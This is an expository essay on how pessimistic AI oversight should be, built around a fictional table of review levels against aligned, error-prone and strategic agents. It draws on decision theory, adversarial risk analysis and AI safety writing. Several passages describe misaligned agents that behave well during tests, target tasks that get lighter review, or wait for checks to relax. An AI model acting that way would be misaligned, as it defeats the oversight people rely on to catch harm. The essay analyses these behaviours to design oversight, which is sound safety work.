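# How Pessimistic AI Oversight Should Be About the Threats It Faces

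## The overseer's choice and the limits of its knowledge

AI oversight means checking what an AI system does and limiting what it may do. It matters most for AI agents, which carry out long tasks, such as writing software or running experiments, with little supervision. The overseer is the person, team or automated system that decides how closely to check each agent's work.

The overseer has to choose how pessimistic to be before it knows what kind of agent it has. The agent may be aligned, which means that it pursues the aims its developers intended. It may mean no harm but make a lot of mistakes. Or it may be misaligned, with aims its developers did not intend, and may work against the overseer while appearing to cooperate. Checking slows down useful work, and an overseer that always prepares for a hostile agent spends a lot of time and money on protection it may never need. An overseer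 that assumes good behaviour avoids this but is badly exposed if it is wrong. The choice is a problem for both decision theory, which studies choices whose results depend on something unknown, and game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses.

### The review example

Suppose the overseer chooses one of three levels of review. Under light review, automated checks run and a person glances at the final result. Under targeted review, a person also reads the outputs that could do the most damage. Under full review, a person reads everything. The agent is in one of three states: aligned, error-prone or strategic. A strategic agent is misaligned and chooses its behaviour taking the overseer's checks into account.

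| | Aligned | Error-prone | Strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light review | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Targeted review | 5 | 8 | 40 |
| Full review | 25 | 26 | 30 |

The numbers are fictional, and nobody has measured them for a real system. Each one is a loss, meaning how much worse off the overseer ends up, in some fixed unit, than if the agent had worked well and nobody had spent anything on checking it. That case is the 0 in the top left corner. The rest of the "aligned" column is the loss from review alone, 5 for targeted and 25 for full. An error-prone agent under light review does 20 units of damage through mistakes that nobody catches. Targeted review reduces that damage to 3 units and full review reduces it to 1, so adding the loss from review gives totals of 8 and 26. A strategic agent does 100 units of damage under light review, 35 under targeted review and 5 under full review, for totals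 of 100, 40 and 30. Even with a strategic agent, the worst of the three, 25 of the 30 units lost under full review come from the review itself.

To choose a row, the overseer needs some view of how likely the columns are. A prior is the set of probabilities it holds before it looks at new evidence. The expected loss of an option is the average of its losses, each weighted by the probability of its state. Say the prior is 0.90 for aligned, 0.09 for error-prone and 0.01 for strategic. Then:

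- Light review: 0.90 × 0 + 0.09 × 20 + 0.01 × 100 = 2.8
- Targeted review: 0.90 × 5 + 0.09 × 8 + 0.01 × 40 = 5.62
- Full review: 0.90 × 25 + 0.09 × 26 + 0.01 × 30 = 25.14

Light review wins easily. The strategic state accounts for 1 of its 2.8 units, and the other 1.8 come from ordinary mistakes.

Evidence can change which level of review the overseer should choose. Suppose it sees a clumsy mistake of a kind that error-prone agents make in half of all weeks, while aligned and strategic agents each make it in one week out of a hundred. The overseer multiplies each prior probability by the chance that that kind of agent makes such a mistake, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This gives its posterior, the probabilities it holds after taking the evidence into account, which are about 0.17 for aligned, 0.83 for error-prone and 0.002 for strategic. The expected losses are now about 16.8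 for light review, 7.6 for targeted and 25.8 for full, so the overseer should switch to targeted review.

In game theory, a zero-sum game is one in which whatever one side gains, the other loses, as in poker. The "strategic" column is close to zero-sum if the model's goal is exactly what the overseer wants to avoid. The other two columns are not, because neither an aligned agent nor a careless one gains from the overseer's losses.

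### Risk and uncertainty

The calculation treats 0.09 and 0.01 as the same sort of number. An overseer could estimate the 0.09 by giving many similar agents many similar tasks and counting how many agents make serious mistakes. It is much harder to say what the overseer could count to estimate the 0.01.

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) sorted probability judgements into three kinds. The first can be calculated in advance, like the chance of rolling a six with a fair die. The second must be worked out from past cases, as when an insurer counts how many buildings of a given type burn down. The third is the estimate, made when there is no valid basis for grouping the case with others. Knight's example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory, whose situation is too unusual for past cases to give the chance of error. He used "risk" for uncertainty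 that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. Decision theorists now speak of Knightian uncertainty, or ambiguity, when a chooser can list the possible outcomes but cannot justify any single probability for them.

Knight thought the distinction was a matter of degree, with every gradation between a well-sorted group of insured lives and a one-off judgement. He doubted that anyone ever faces a case with no basis of comparison. He also thought that the distinction might make little difference to how someone bets. He wrote that a man who knows only that an urn holds red and black balls would in practice have to act as if the chances of drawing either colour were equal.

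Forty years later Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that people do not act like that. Imagine an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in a proportion nobody has told you. You will draw one ball, and you can choose between bets that pay $100:

| Bet | Pays if the ball is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| I | red | 1/3 |
| II | black | somewhere from 0 to 2/3 |
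| III | red or yellow | somewhere from 1/3 to 1 |
| IV | black or yellow | 2/3 |

Most people choose I over II and IV over III. Each choice looks sensible, but no single set of probabilities can produce both. Someone who picks I over II because of the odds must think red more likely than black, while someone who picks IV over III for the same reason must think "black or yellow" more likely than "red or yellow", and therefore black more likely than red. The choices break a rule that the statistician Leonard Savage called the sure-thing principle: if two options pay the same in some state, what they pay there should not affect the choice between them. People seem to prefer bets whose odds they know. Looking only at the worst outcome would not explain their choices, since all four bets can pay nothing.

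Ellsberg's evidence was informal. He put the question to colleagues, and some, including the economist Paul Samuelson, kept to the axioms. Others stuck to their choices even after reflecting on the contradiction, and Ellsberg reported that Savage himself was among them. This group interested Ellsberg because a preference that survives reflection might threaten a theory of rational choice, while a mistake that people withdraw once they see it does not.

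Later experimental results are less clear-cut. In *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023) offered subjects a choice between a bet with a known 49% chance of winning and a bet on either green or yellow from an urn containing only green and yellow balls in an unknown mix. Under any single prior, green or yellow has at least a 50% chance of winning, so the 49% bet cannot be best. Yet 45% of subjects chose it. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa gave a well-known argument against this choice, which is that tossing a coin to decide between green and yellow gives a 50% chance of winning whatever is in the urn. When subjects watched a video of that argument, 27% chose the 49% bet. When they also watched a second video, which pointed out that the bet still has unknown odds after the toss, 58% chose it.

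In another version, the experimenters offered to toss the coin for the subject. Of those who saw no videos, 37% chose the known bet, compared with 23% of those who saw both. Kuzmics and colleagues think the pattern supports the view that many people want to avoid ambiguity even when they understand the problem. That may be right, but the groups had only 44 to 60 people, and chance could account for the rise from 45% to 58%. The choice of the 23% is hard to defend on either view, since they turned down a known 50% chance of winning for a 49% chance.

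This preference was even more common in a larger experiment, *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox* (2023). In a nationally representative sample of 708 Americans, 55% preferred a known risk to an ambiguous bet that always had the better chance of winning. So some of the dislike of unknown odds is a preference that people act on even when it lowers their chance of winning, and an overseer could easily share it. If it adds review only because it is uneasy about being unable to put a number on the threat, it may be choosing the worse option. A good argument for extra caution has to identify the losses that caution prevents.

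### Is the chance of a strategic model ambiguous?

Ellsberg's signs of ambiguity include scanty, unreliable or conflicting information and wide differences in people's expectations. One of his examples was "the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent". Most of these signs apply to a new AI model. Few earlier models are available for comparison, and their record carries over only partly because they differed in training and ability. A strategic model would also have a reason to behave well during tests, so a clean result is weaker evidence about it than about a careless model.

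Developers often rate the risk from their own models in words rather than numbers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk that the company's deployed models would take misaligned actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", but said the evidence could still plausibly support the older rating. If the same evidence can plausibly support either rating, it is hard to see what would justify choosing a figure like 0.01 over 0.005 or 0.03.

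Whether that matters depends on the decision. In the review example, suppose the ratio of aligned to error-prone agents stays at ten to one and only the chance of a strategic agent varies. Light review then has the lowest expected loss when that chance is below about 5.4%, targeted review when it is between 5.4% and about 66%, and full review when it is higher. An overseer who can justify any probability from 0.1% to 3% can therefore easily choose light review, even though the range is wide. The choice is hard when the range includes 5.4%.

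Suppose one well-informed colleague puts the chance at 1% and another at 10%. Light review is better by 2.8 units at 1%, and targeted review is better by 2.9 units at 10%. Averaging their estimates gives 5.5%, where the two kinds of review are almost tied.

### The strict Bayesian's reply

A strict Bayesian holds that a rational chooser always has one set of probabilities, however rough, and picks the option with the lowest expected loss. On this view, probability covers every kind of uncertainty. We can learn what the overseer believes from the odds at which it would bet that the model is strategic or, if it won't name any, from what it does. In the example, an overseer that prefers light to targeted review acts as if the chance that the model is strategic were below about 5.4%, even if it says it doesn't know the chance.

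Scott Alexander makes a version of this case in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. A fair coin has a 50% chance of heads, and so does a coin you know to be biased without knowing which way. The number describes the balance between outcomes, and how much you know is a separate question. Alexander accepts that people are less sure of their probabilities about AI than of those about elections or the weather, but thinks a probability is still the best way to state a tentative opinion. He also points to forecasters whose probabilities for one-off political events are well calibrated, meaning that things they call 17% likely happen about 17% of the time.

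That last point partly answers Knight, who had anticipated it. He noted that where nobody can group the events, one can still group a single person's judgements and ask how often that person has been right. But building such a record requires questions whose answers become known, such as who won an election. The question "was this model strategic?" has been settled in few cases, and the count would miss any model that successfully hid its aims. Skill at forecasting politics may carry over to AI, though it is hard to say how far.

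Ellsberg has an exasperated critic raise another Bayesian objection. Your probabilities already give the bad possibilities the weight you thought they deserved, so if you add weight because you feel unsure, you count them twice. Ellsberg's imagined chooser answers that he would happily back his best guess if the stakes were pennies. When the stakes are high and the guess rests on little evidence, he also wants to know how much he could reasonably expect to lose if it is wrong.

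The Bayesian seems right that an overseer can always name a probability, and that doing so is better than saying only "low" or "very low". The Bayesian can also make some use of the overseer's lack of confidence in that number. An overseer that expects its 1% estimate to change a lot as evidence comes in should be willing to put more resources into tests, and should prefer decisions it can undo. But the betting argument does not establish that the overseer should base its choice on one number when other, equally defensible numbers lead to a different choice.

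An overseer can take three main stances towards this problem. A minimax overseer prepares for the worst case by choosing the option whose largest possible loss is smallest, regardless of probabilities. It has to decide which cases are realistic enough to count and how much it will sacrifice when nothing is wrong. A robust Bayesian overseer keeps a set of priors and picks the option that does best under the least favourable one, so it has to decide how wide the set should be and what evidence would narrow it. An adaptive overseer changes its defences according to how the agent has behaved so far, but it has to ask whether that behaviour is representative or whether the agent put on an act because it knew the overseer was learning from it.

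## Telling an adversary from an accident

How pessimistic an overseer should be depends partly on whether the threat responds to the overseer's defences. A burglar may choose a house because its back door has no lock, but a river does not rise more often because a town's flood wall is low. Weak defences let both do more harm, so an overseer cannot tell an adversary from an accident by the amount of harm.

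A threat is an adversary if gaps in the defence raise the probability of the harmful event, and an accident if that probability is the same whatever the defence. The probability is measured before any check can stop the event, when the burglar tries the door or the water rises. If *a* is the event and *d* is the defence, P(*a* | *d*) varies with *d* only for an adversary.

By this test, random faults are accidents. The error-prone agent in the review example makes the same mistakes at every level of review, and its damage falls from 20 units to 3 or 1 only because reviewers catch more of them. An outside attacker who studies a company's defences before choosing a target is an adversary. A misaligned model in use could be either. It is an adversary if, like the strategic agent, it considers the checks when deciding what to do. But it might instead pursue an aim its developers didn't intend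 in the same way whether or not anyone is looking. An overseer can treat that model like a fault and count how often it goes wrong.

A training process that happens to produce misaligned models is usually an accident too, because weaknesses in the overseer's later checks don't cause it to produce more of them. But if the developer keeps adjusting the training until its models pass a particular safety test, this favours whatever passes, including models that pass for the wrong reasons. A flaw in the test then makes those models more common, so the training process meets the definition of an adversary even though it has no aims.

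### What changes when the threat can choose

Computer security offers an early example of how much harder an adversary makes it to get a system right. Computers use cryptographic protocols to identify users and authenticate transactions. These protocols may involve only two to five messages, yet Anderson and Needham reported in *Programming Satan's Computer* that people kept finding bugs in well-known protocols years after they were published. Anderson and Needham blamed this on an opponent who can alter messages at will. Such an opponent can look for a fault that would almost never occur by chance, and ordinary use mostly reveals faults that occur often.

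An adversary also changes where a defender should focus its effort. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine an attacker who can carry out one of two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or partly against both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. Based on those probabilities, the defender expects plan B and protects against it. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, there is a 40% chance that it learns B will fail and tries A instead. Expected deaths are then 180,000 if the defender protected only against B and 144,000 if it split its effort. The defender does worse by relying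 on its own probabilities, even though they were reasonable given what it knew, because the attacker chooses its plan with better information.

Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, found a similar contrast for a defender dividing a limited budget among many sites. The best policy is to concentrate the money where it has the most effect when the threat is chance, but to spread it to reduce the damage possible at the most vulnerable sites when the threat is a strategic opponent.

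Records of past incidents can mislead for the same reason. In another of Brown and Cox's invented examples, attacks of type B work about twice as often as attacks of type A, both for skilled attackers and for unskilled ones. Yet in the overall record A succeeded 46% of the time and B only 11%, because skilled attackers mostly used A and unskilled ones mostly used B. A defender who relies on the overall rates and strengthens protection against A therefore pushes attackers towards the method that works better. An overseer's incident log has the same weakness if some of the agents it covers are strategic, because it records what they chose to do under the old level of review.

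### Six reasons for assuming the worst

People who work on AI safety often assume that things will go as badly as they could. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, the researcher Buck Shlegeris (2021) argued that they do this for several different reasons, which they often confuse. Telling the reasons apart matters because each calls for a different reply to the objection that a scenario is far-fetched.

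One reason for pessimism is that something is optimising against you. In that case, you aren't safe just because disastrous actions are rare, since the adversary is searching for them. To rebut this, an objector has to show that nothing is selecting for harmful actions, that no such actions exist, or that they are too hard for the adversary to find.

A second reason is that a process with no hostile purpose is drawing from possibilities that are mostly bad. Shlegeris's example is an argument by Evan Hubinger and colleagues that training has more paths to a deceptive model than to a robustly aligned one. Here the objector can dispute the proportions. If half the models that training might find are aligned, training has a 50% chance of producing an aligned one.

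Removing only some of a misaligned model's strategies achieves little, because the model will look for one that still works. Training does not search for ways to produce a bad model, so the risk depends on how common bad models are. Shlegeris admitted that he had confused these two arguments until the day before he wrote the post.

In the review example, suppose a strategic model could do its 100 units of damage under light review in any of ten ways, and the overseer closes five of them. A fault that struck one of the ten at random would now do half as much damage on average. A strategic model would use one of the five that remain and still do 100 units, so a 1% chance that the model is strategic still adds 1 unit to the expected loss. If the developer improves its training so that only 0.5% of models turn out strategic, the added loss falls to 0.5 units.

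The contrast is a little too sharp, because it assumes that the five remaining ways are as good for the model as the five it lost. They may do less damage or be more likely to get it caught. Targeted review leaves many routes open but cuts the strategic model's damage from 100 units to 35, because people read the outputs that could do the most harm. A partial defence can be worth a lot if it removes the adversary's best options, so counting the options it removes is a poor way to judge its value.

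Shlegeris's other reasons for assuming the worst apply even without an adversary. Researchers may want a solution that works in general. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, though usually nobody does, because a method that is safe under that assumption is also safe in easier cases. Shlegeris would give up the assumption if someone showed that it made the problem impossible to solve. The loss that a precaution causes seems an equally good objection. Full review limits the loss to 30 units with any of the three agents, but the loss is still 25 units when the agent is aligned.

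People may also concentrate on bad scenarios because their work makes the most difference there. Suppose the chance of catastrophe, *p*, falls along an S-shaped logistic curve as safety work accumulates. The benefit of a little more work is then proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is about 25 times as large when *p* is 50% as when it is 1%. Someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely should therefore work on scenarios worse than they expect, and someone who thinks it very likely should work on better ones. One possible objection is that too many people already work on the 50% scenarios, or that progress is easier elsewhere.

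Another reason for pessimism is that small gaps can add up. If there are a hundred independent possible failures, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, the chance of at least one is about 9.5%. Someone who objects that each failure is unlikely still has to show that there are far fewer possible failures than there appear to be, or that closing the gaps isn't worthwhile.

The last reason, which Shlegeris credits to Ryan Greenblatt, is that people's plans tend to be too optimistic. A good record of past forecasts by the same people would weaken this argument. Without such a record, the argument supports correcting by about the size of people's usual error, which may be far less pessimistic than assuming the worst case.

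One reviewer complained that the post "reads like a list of things with no clear through-line" and offers stock replies without explaining how the arguments differ. Another found that the post cleared up a confusion they hadn't known they had. The complaint is fair, but the post includes a partial remedy from Mary Phuong, who suggested separating the question of when to believe that things will go badly from the question of when to focus your efforts on the cases where they do.

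An overseer deciding how closely to review an agent mainly needs to know how likely the agent is to be strategic. Wanting a general solution and wanting to do the most useful work are reasons to choose a research topic. A researcher who thinks any given model has a 1% chance of being strategic could sensibly spend years on defences against strategic models and still choose light review in the example.

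### Putting probabilities on an adversary's choices

An overseer who believes it may face an adversary has to predict what the adversary will do. *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (Kadane and Larkey, 1982) argues that a player needs only probabilities for the opponent's moves, and should then choose whatever has the best expected result. On this view, the player doesn't need to find a Nash equilibrium, which is what game theorists usually look for: a combination of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. Kadane and Larkey treated the opponent's aims, beliefs and even rationality as empirical questions, as Levi (1998) explains in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium*. Players who all follow Kadane and Larkey's advice may not end up at an equilibrium.

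The game theorist John Harsanyi replied in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982) that this throws away important information. If the players are rational and expect each other to be, that limits what each can reasonably believe about the others. Harsanyi thought game theory could help players form sensible expectations even when they don't expect each other to be fully rational.

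In the lecture slides *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, Banks quotes Roger Myerson, another game theorist, on a practical difficulty. To predict my opponent, I may have to work out what a rational opponent would expect me to do, but I was predicting the opponent in order to decide what to do.

*Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling* (Rios, Rios Insua and Banks, 2009) presents adversarial risk analysis as a way to support one side, the defender, without solving both sides' problems at once. The defender puts probabilities on what the attacker wants and believes, works out the attacker's best action for each combination, and uses the results to estimate how likely each action is. The defender then chooses the defence with the best expected result.

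The defender can also be unsure how the attacker reasons. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, suggest spreading probability over several methods. The attacker might seek an equilibrium, not reason about the defender at all, or assume that the defender isn't reasoning about the attacker. This allows the defender to stop Myerson's regress after a few steps, when it has no more information. Banks and colleagues cite studies in which people rarely went beyond two levels of "I think that you think", except in highly structured games such as chess. Because these studies are of people, they give an overseer little reason to expect an AI model to stop at two levels.

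*Adversarial Risk Analysis as a Decomposition Method for Structured Expert Judgement Modelling*, by Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues, illustrates the steps with a small example. A failed attack is worth 0 to the attacker, a successful one is worth 1, and doing nothing is worth some amount *u* in between, so the attacker attacks if it thinks its chance of success is greater than *u*. The defender doesn't know *u*, but thinks low values are more likely than high ones, with an average of 1/3. The defender also thinks the attacker would put its chance of success between 0.5 and 1 without a defence, and between 0.1 and 0.4 with one. Simulating many such attackers gives a 92% chance of an attack on the undefended target and a 43% chance on the defended one. P(*a* | *d*) therefore changes with *d*, as the test for an adversary requires.

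Such a number can change the overseer's decision. Suppose the overseer is certain that its model is strategic, and that the damage in the review example occurs only if the model acts. If the model always acts, full review is better than targeted review, with a loss of 30 against 40. Now use the 43% as the chance that it acts under targeted review. The expected loss under targeted review falls to 5 + 0.43 × 35, or about 20, while the loss under full review is at least 25 even if the model never acts. So an overseer can be sure that it faces an adversary and still have good reason not to choose the heaviest defence. But it has to consider whether the model has been deterred or is only waiting for the review to relax.

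Banks and colleagues complain that game theory tends to give "pessimistic and expensive" solutions because it assumes the opponent will do the most damage possible, while real opponents are often less ruthless or less calculating. Their disagreement with Harsanyi is narrower. In his approach to unknown opponents, a player assigns probabilities to several "types" of opponent with different aims. Banks and colleagues show that this approach and adversarial risk analysis recommend the same defence when the attacker sees the defence before acting. The two can differ when each side has to choose without seeing the other's choice.

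It is less clear how good the resulting probabilities are. Ríos Insua and colleagues argue that building up a probability from its parts gives a more precise estimate than asking an expert for it directly. They report a variance of about 0.00002 for the built-up estimate and 0.056 for the direct one. But the first figure is only the random error in a simulation with 10,000 draws, and more draws would shrink it however bad the expert's guesses about the attacker were. A better argument for the method is that it forces experts to state those guesses separately, so others can dispute them.

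*Adversarial Graph Traversal* (2026) provides some experimental support. It uses the example of a convoy crossing a city during an insurgency, and in its designed experiment, travellers who used adversarial risk analysis had an advantage. But the traveller starts with a prior over types of opponent, and the advantage could easily disappear against a type she left out.

Brown and Cox have a deeper worry, that an attacker who learns the defender's estimates can make them wrong. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns the ranking. It avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them and the bottom two because they probably won't work, so it chooses the middle one. The attacks the experts ranked as most likely then have no chance of happening. Brown and Cox recommend the robust Bayesian stance, which uses a set of possible probabilities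 instead of a single estimate. An overseer that keeps its estimates secret avoids this problem, but it may still not know what the model has learned about its defences.

### Motives and options

One way to avoid estimating an adversary's aims is to build defences that would work whatever those aims were. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, thinks AI safety researchers give such defences too much attention. Carlsmith distinguishes motivation control, shaping what an AI wants, from option control, shaping what it is able to do. In Carlsmith's view, researchers have concentrated on the extreme form of each, looking for an AI they could trust with any amount of power or for safeguards that would work against an AI with the worst possible motives, and have neglected the combinations in between.

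Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could try to steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it, and if she does, she will have to live abroad under a false identity. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money on those terms, how happy she is in her job, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how afraid she is of getting caught. Her employer needs these factors together to make honesty the better choice for her, which can happen even if she is corruptible and theft is possible.

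The same reasoning applies to the attacker who attacks when its chance of success exceeds *u*. Option control lowers that chance, and motivation control can raise *u* by making the attacker more content with doing nothing. If the defender had reason to think *u* was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, with an average of 1/2 instead of 1/3, the chance of an attack on the defended target would fall from 43% to 25% with no change in the defence.

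An overseer may know very little about a model's motives, and with a new model has nothing comparable to an employer's long experience of what people want and fear. A defence that works against any motives makes that ignorance matter less, and Carlsmith accepts that the extreme cases offer extra comfort and are simpler to analyse.

Carlsmith also describes a situation in which moderate defences would do little good. A superintelligent AI that could easily take over the world by many different methods would have little reason to fear failure. If it objected to some of the methods, it could probably find others, so even a slight preference for having that power might be enough for it to act. A less capable model runs a greater risk of failing and getting caught, so its other motives can still affect whether it tries. An overseer that assumes the worst motives in that kind of model will sometimes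 spend resources guarding against an attack the model would never have attempted.

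## Preparing for the worst case

An overseer that cannot justify a probability for a strategic agent can use a rule that needs no probabilities. The best known such rule, minimax loss, picks the option whose largest possible loss is smallest. The statistician Abraham Wald developed it in the 1940s as part of a general theory of decisions. His reason, quoted in the economist Charles Manski's *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), was that a minimax solution seems reasonable when a prior doesn't exist or the chooser doesn't know it.

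Write *L*(*d*, *s*) for the loss from defence *d* when the true state is *s*. The overseer then picks the *d* that minimises

max over *s* of *L*(*d*, *s*).

In the review example, the largest losses are 100 for light review, 40 for targeted and 30 for full, so a minimax overseer chooses full review. All three figures come from the "strategic" column, so the other two columns don't affect the choice.

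Leonard Savage proposed a different rule in 1951. An overseer that loses 30 units to a strategic agent under full review could not have done any better, since 30 is the lowest figure in that column. Savage's rule counts only the part of a loss that a better choice would have avoided. This is the regret:

*R*(*d*, *s*) = *L*(*d*, *s*) − min over *d′* of *L*(*d′*, *s*),

where *d′* runs over all the available options. Minimax regret picks the *d* whose largest regret is smallest. The lowest losses in the three columns are 0, 8 and 30, and subtracting them gives the regrets:

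| | Aligned | Error-prone | Strategic | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light review | 0 | 12 | 70 | 70 |
| Targeted review | 5 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Full review | 25 | 18 | 0 | 25 |

Minimax regret therefore favours targeted review, because under this rule the 25 units that full review wastes on an aligned agent count as much as 25 units of avoidable damage from a strategic one.

The overseer can slightly reduce its largest expected regret by choosing at random. If it picks targeted review with probability 5/6 and full review with probability 1/6, its expected regret is 8.33 with an aligned agent (5/6 × 5 + 1/6 × 25), 3 with an error-prone one and 8.33 with a strategic one. No other mixture has a lower maximum. Under minimax loss, mixing doesn't help, because any chance of a lighter review raises the expected loss from a strategic agent above 30.

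Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, defends a form of mixing in which a planner gives one medical treatment to part of a population and another to the rest. Giving everyone treatment A risks a large error if B is better, while splitting the population guarantees some error but limits its size. An overseer could likewise send a sixth of its tasks to full review and the rest to lighter review, but this would limit the error in the same way only if the damage is spread evenly across tasks. A strategic agent that could tell which tasks got the lighter review might save its damage for those.

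### What the argument for minimax assumes

The *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* entry *Statistical game* describes a statistical decision as a zero-sum game between a statistician and nature, in which nature's payoff is the statistician's loss. John Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) compared rules for making decisions in such games by the axioms they satisfy. But the best argument for minimax loss requires an opponent with an interest in the statistician's losses, and nature has none.

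That argument has three premises: the opponent wants our loss, so whatever is worst for us is best for it; it knows our strategy before it chooses its own; and it can carry out its best response to that strategy. If all three are true, the worst case is an accurate forecast rather than a pessimistic one. The loss from each option will be the largest figure in its row, so an overseer that picks the option where that figure is smallest will lose the least.

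Accidents involve no opponent. An error-prone agent makes the same mistakes at every level of review, so the overseer should weigh those mistakes by how often they happen.

The same applies to which kind of agent the overseer has, because training settles whether the agent is strategic before the overseer chooses a level of review. A strategic agent does choose how to act, and the "strategic" column can be read as the result of its best response to each level of review. The argument therefore supports assuming the worst about how a strategic agent will behave, but not assuming that the agent is strategic. Applying minimax loss to the whole table involves both assumptions.

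The premise that an opponent wants our loss is false when its aims only partly conflict with ours. Suppose a strategic agent could do 100 units of damage under light review, but another action would serve its own aims better and do only 15. It would take that action instead. The largest loss under light review would then be 20, from an error-prone agent. Full review would no longer be the minimax choice, because its loss is at least 25 in every state.

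Limited ability undermines the other two premises. An agent may guess wrong if it cannot find out how closely people check its work, and even if it knows, it may fail at what it tries. If a strategic agent's attempts failed half the time at every level of review, its damage would halve, and the losses in its column would be 50, 22.5 and 27.5. Targeted review would then be the minimax choice. In this example, the switch comes once the agent fails more than a third of the time.

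Full review still keeps the loss to 30 or less in every listed state, whichever premise fails. But the overseer no longer has a reason to think that it couldn't have done better.

### Adding a state in which everything goes badly

One way to test a rule is to change something that should not matter. Suppose the overseer adds a fourth state to its table, a disaster that review can do almost nothing about, with losses of 500 under light review, 510 under targeted and 505 under full. Each of these is now the largest loss in its row, and the one for light review is the smallest, so a minimax overseer switches from full review to light review. This reduces its loss in a disaster from 505 units to 500 but exposes it to 100 units of loss from a strategic agent.

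*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) gives this as a main reason planners prefer regret. The regrets in the doomed state are only 0, 10 and 5, so the largest regrets stay at 70, 10 and 25, and targeted review is still the choice. In the best mixture, the share of full review rises only from 17% to about 20%.

The worst case can be an ordinary expense. Anderson and Zachary describe a planner deciding how much electricity generation Britain should build. If homes switch to hydrogen heating, the country will have to pay for hydrogen infrastructure whatever the planner does, yet under minimax loss that expense can determine how many power stations to build. This violates a principle stated in TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010), that adding the same amount to every entry in a column should not change the choice. In the review example,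 adding 100 to the "aligned" column moves a minimax overseer from full review to light. Regret is unaffected because the added amount cancels when the overseer subtracts the lowest loss in the column.

Anderson and Zachary also compared the rules on random problems with two equally likely scenarios, three options and costs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under minimax loss and 0.329 under minimax regret. This advantage for minimax regret is small, and it may not carry over to real problems, where costs are not drawn at random.

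### Adding an option that nobody will choose

Minimax regret has a different weakness. Suppose someone points out that the overseer could suspend the agent, with losses of 60 if it is aligned, 60 if it is error-prone and 5 if it is strategic. The lowest loss in the "strategic" column falls from 30 to 5, and every other option's regret there rises by 25:

| | Aligned | Error-prone | Strategic | Largest regret |
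|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light review | 0 | 12 | 95 | 95 |
| Targeted review | 5 | 0 | 35 | 35 |
| Full review | 25 | 18 | 25 | 25 |
| Suspension | 60 | 52 | 0 | 60 |

The overseer now chooses full review. Its preference between targeted and full review has reversed, even though the losses from each have not changed and it does not suspend the agent. Minimax loss avoids this reversal, because suspension has a largest loss of 60 and does not change the losses from the other options.

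The statistician Herman Chernoff thought this a very serious defect in 1954, because he felt that an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the others. Decision theorists call this condition the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Manski points out that Chernoff gave no further argument for it, and replies that breaking the condition matters only if it makes the chooser worse off. Breaking it never forces the chooser to take an option that another option beats or equals in every state. The economist Amartya Sen also argued that we cannot settle the matter with such axioms alone and must look at the context.

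The problem is worse in oversight because people with a stake in the answer may write the list of options. Anderson and Zachary prove that any option that is uniquely best in some scenario can become the minimax regret choice if someone adds another option with suitable payoffs. An advocate of light review could therefore propose a venture that gains 70 units if the agent is aligned and loses 100 otherwise. Nobody would choose the venture, but adding it would make the largest regrets 70 for light review, 75 for targeted review, 95 for full review and 92 for the venture, so the rule would select light review.

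Withdrawing an option that minimax regret would not select can still change what it does select, which is a practical concern for public planners. Britain's National Grid has used the rule, under the name "least worst regret", in its yearly decisions about which network projects to start. Anderson and Zachary give an invented example with three projects, X, Y and Z. The rule selects only Y when all three are available, but selects both X and Y when Z is withdrawn. A firm that wanted to stop X could therefore do so by proposing Z.

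There are partial remedies. The version of minimax regret in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) satisfies a weaker condition, under which new options cannot change the choice among the old ones if they are never strictly the best in any state. Suspension affected the choice only because it was the best response to a strategic agent. If its loss there had been 35 instead of 5, it would have changed nothing. So an overseer needs to scrutinize only proposals that would be the best option in some state, and ask whether it would ever adopt them. It could also compare each loss with that of the median option in the same state, which Anderson and Zachary find harder to manipulate. In the review example, this keeps targeted review in first place with or without suspension.

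### Harsanyi's objection

The most famous attack on worst-case reasoning came from a dispute about justice. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing the basic institutions of their society without knowing their own position in it. He argued that they would use maximin, which is minimax loss stated in terms of gains, and so judge each arrangement by how its worst-off members fared.

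Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, replied with an example in which you live in New York and have two job offers, a dull and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago. To take the Chicago job you have to fly there the next day, and the plane might crash. If you follow maximin, you must take the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job is, and you can never cross a street either, because a car might hit you.

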